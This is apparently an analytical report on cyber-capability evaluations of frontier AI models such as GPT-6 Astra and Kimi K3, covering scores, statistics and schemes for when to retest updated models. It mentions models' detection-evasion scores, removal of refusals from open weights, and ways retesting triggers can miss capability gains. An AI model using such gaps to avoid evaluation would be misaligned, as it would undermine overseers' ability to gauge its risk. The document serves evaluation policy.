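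Irregular concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result on Zero Energy, a network that AISI also calls hardened, because the models there started with internal access, some defences were off, and nobody was monitoring for attacks. Irregular's more detailed scores suggest that the lack of monitoring is important. On its smaller challenges, Astra scored 100% in both network attacks and vulnerability research, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, but in evasion Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A model that has become much better at breaking into systems but no better at avoiding detection might still do badly on a network with active defenders.

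### Kimi K3 before its weights were published

Governments have a particular reason to test open-weight models early, because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July.

The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They used two main tests:

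| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was clearly behind the leading models. The completion counts alone are some evidence of this, as Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.02 for 1 in 10 against 7 in 10, and *p* = 0.06 against 6 in 10. The ExploitBench result is much stronger evidence. The institutes also placed K3 on a general scale of cyber ability, but they based its position on ExploitBench alone and warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

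K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks, so removing its refusals after downloading the weights would probably not raise its scores on these tests much. Further training on cyber tasks could make more difference, but the hosted test can't show how much.

The institutes last updated the assessment on 12 August, 16 days after the weights were due. The text still said the weights were yet to be published, and the institutes reported no repeat of the tests on published weights. The July scores carry over to the downloadable model only if Moonshot published the same checkpoint and people run it at a similar reasoning effort. The assessment doesn't specify the effort level used in the tests.

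Repeating the evaluation would be worthwhile even if the checkpoints were identical, because testers with the weights could run their full set of tests on their own computers instead of relying on Moonshot's hosting. Repeating only the ten attempts at The Last Ones would be much less useful. A model with a true completion rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so a result of 0 in 10 would be very weak evidence of whether the published weights differed from the hosted ones.

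According to Help Net Security, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. It will then matter more whether results from testing a hosted model also hold for its published weights, because if the hosted test misses a dangerous ability, a government could discover it only after the weights are public.

### Retesting every update or only some

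Retesting every update is easiest to justify for automated tests, because they are cheap. Twelve runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and $5,100 at GPT-6 Astra's. A full set of attempts at AISI's CTFs, with the 50-million-token limit, costs around $3,550. These amounts are small for a company that trains frontier models.

The other burdens are harder to reduce. Someone has to check transcripts for cheating and refusals, and some tests need scarce specialists to guide the model through attacks on real software. Outside testers also need access before each release. The median GPT-6 Astra run took almost two days, so a tester with four days of access could complete a dozen runs only by doing several at once.

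Retesting is also more useful for some models than for others. If a developer already treats a model as Critical, new cyber tests can't raise its rating, although they can show that attacks have become cheaper. For a model just below a threshold, a small improvement could change which safeguards it needs. By that reasoning, OpenAI had more to learn from running VulnLMP on the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol than from confirming that GPT-6.2 Astra was still Critical.

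One alternative is to retest only after defined changes, with different tests for each. Such a scheme might look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, for any purpose | A short CTF suite and one range |
| Training on cybersecurity or advanced coding | The full set, including expert-led tests |
| Higher maximum reasoning effort, new tools or a new scaffold | Long tasks and ranges |
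| Safeguards only | Refusal and jailbreak tests |
| Publication of the weights | The full set on the published files |

The short suite serves as a screen, so it must be sensitive enough to detect a real change. Suppose it has 71 tasks with five attempts each, and the average variance of a single attempt on a given task is 0.1, because the model solves most tasks either almost every time or almost never. The run-to-run standard error of one score is √(0.1/355), or 1.7 percentage points, and that of the difference between two versions is √2 times as large, or 2.4 points. Testers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 7 points. They would usually miss a change of 2 points, and they would miss almost any improvement if the old version already scored 97%.

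Small changes can also add up. If five updates each add 2 points and testers compare each version only with the previous one, there is roughly an even chance that no update will trigger a full test. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would almost certainly reveal the total gain of 10 points. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided this problem by measuring its triggers from the last comprehensive assessment.

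Triggers based on computation or time are easier to apply but can miss important changes. Only ten weeks passed between the release of GPT-6 Astra and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a six-month timer would not have required a new test. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute would probably have missed the change between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, whose completions of The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Neither trigger would require a new test after a switch to a new scaffold or a higher effort setting.

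Triggers defined in words, such as "material increase in performance", cover more kinds of change, but they are partly circular, because the developer may have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Automatically screening every new checkpoint largely solves this problem. It also makes it easier to judge whether the results still carried over apply to the new version, provided the developer publishes the screening scores for both versions and lists the tests it didn't repeat.
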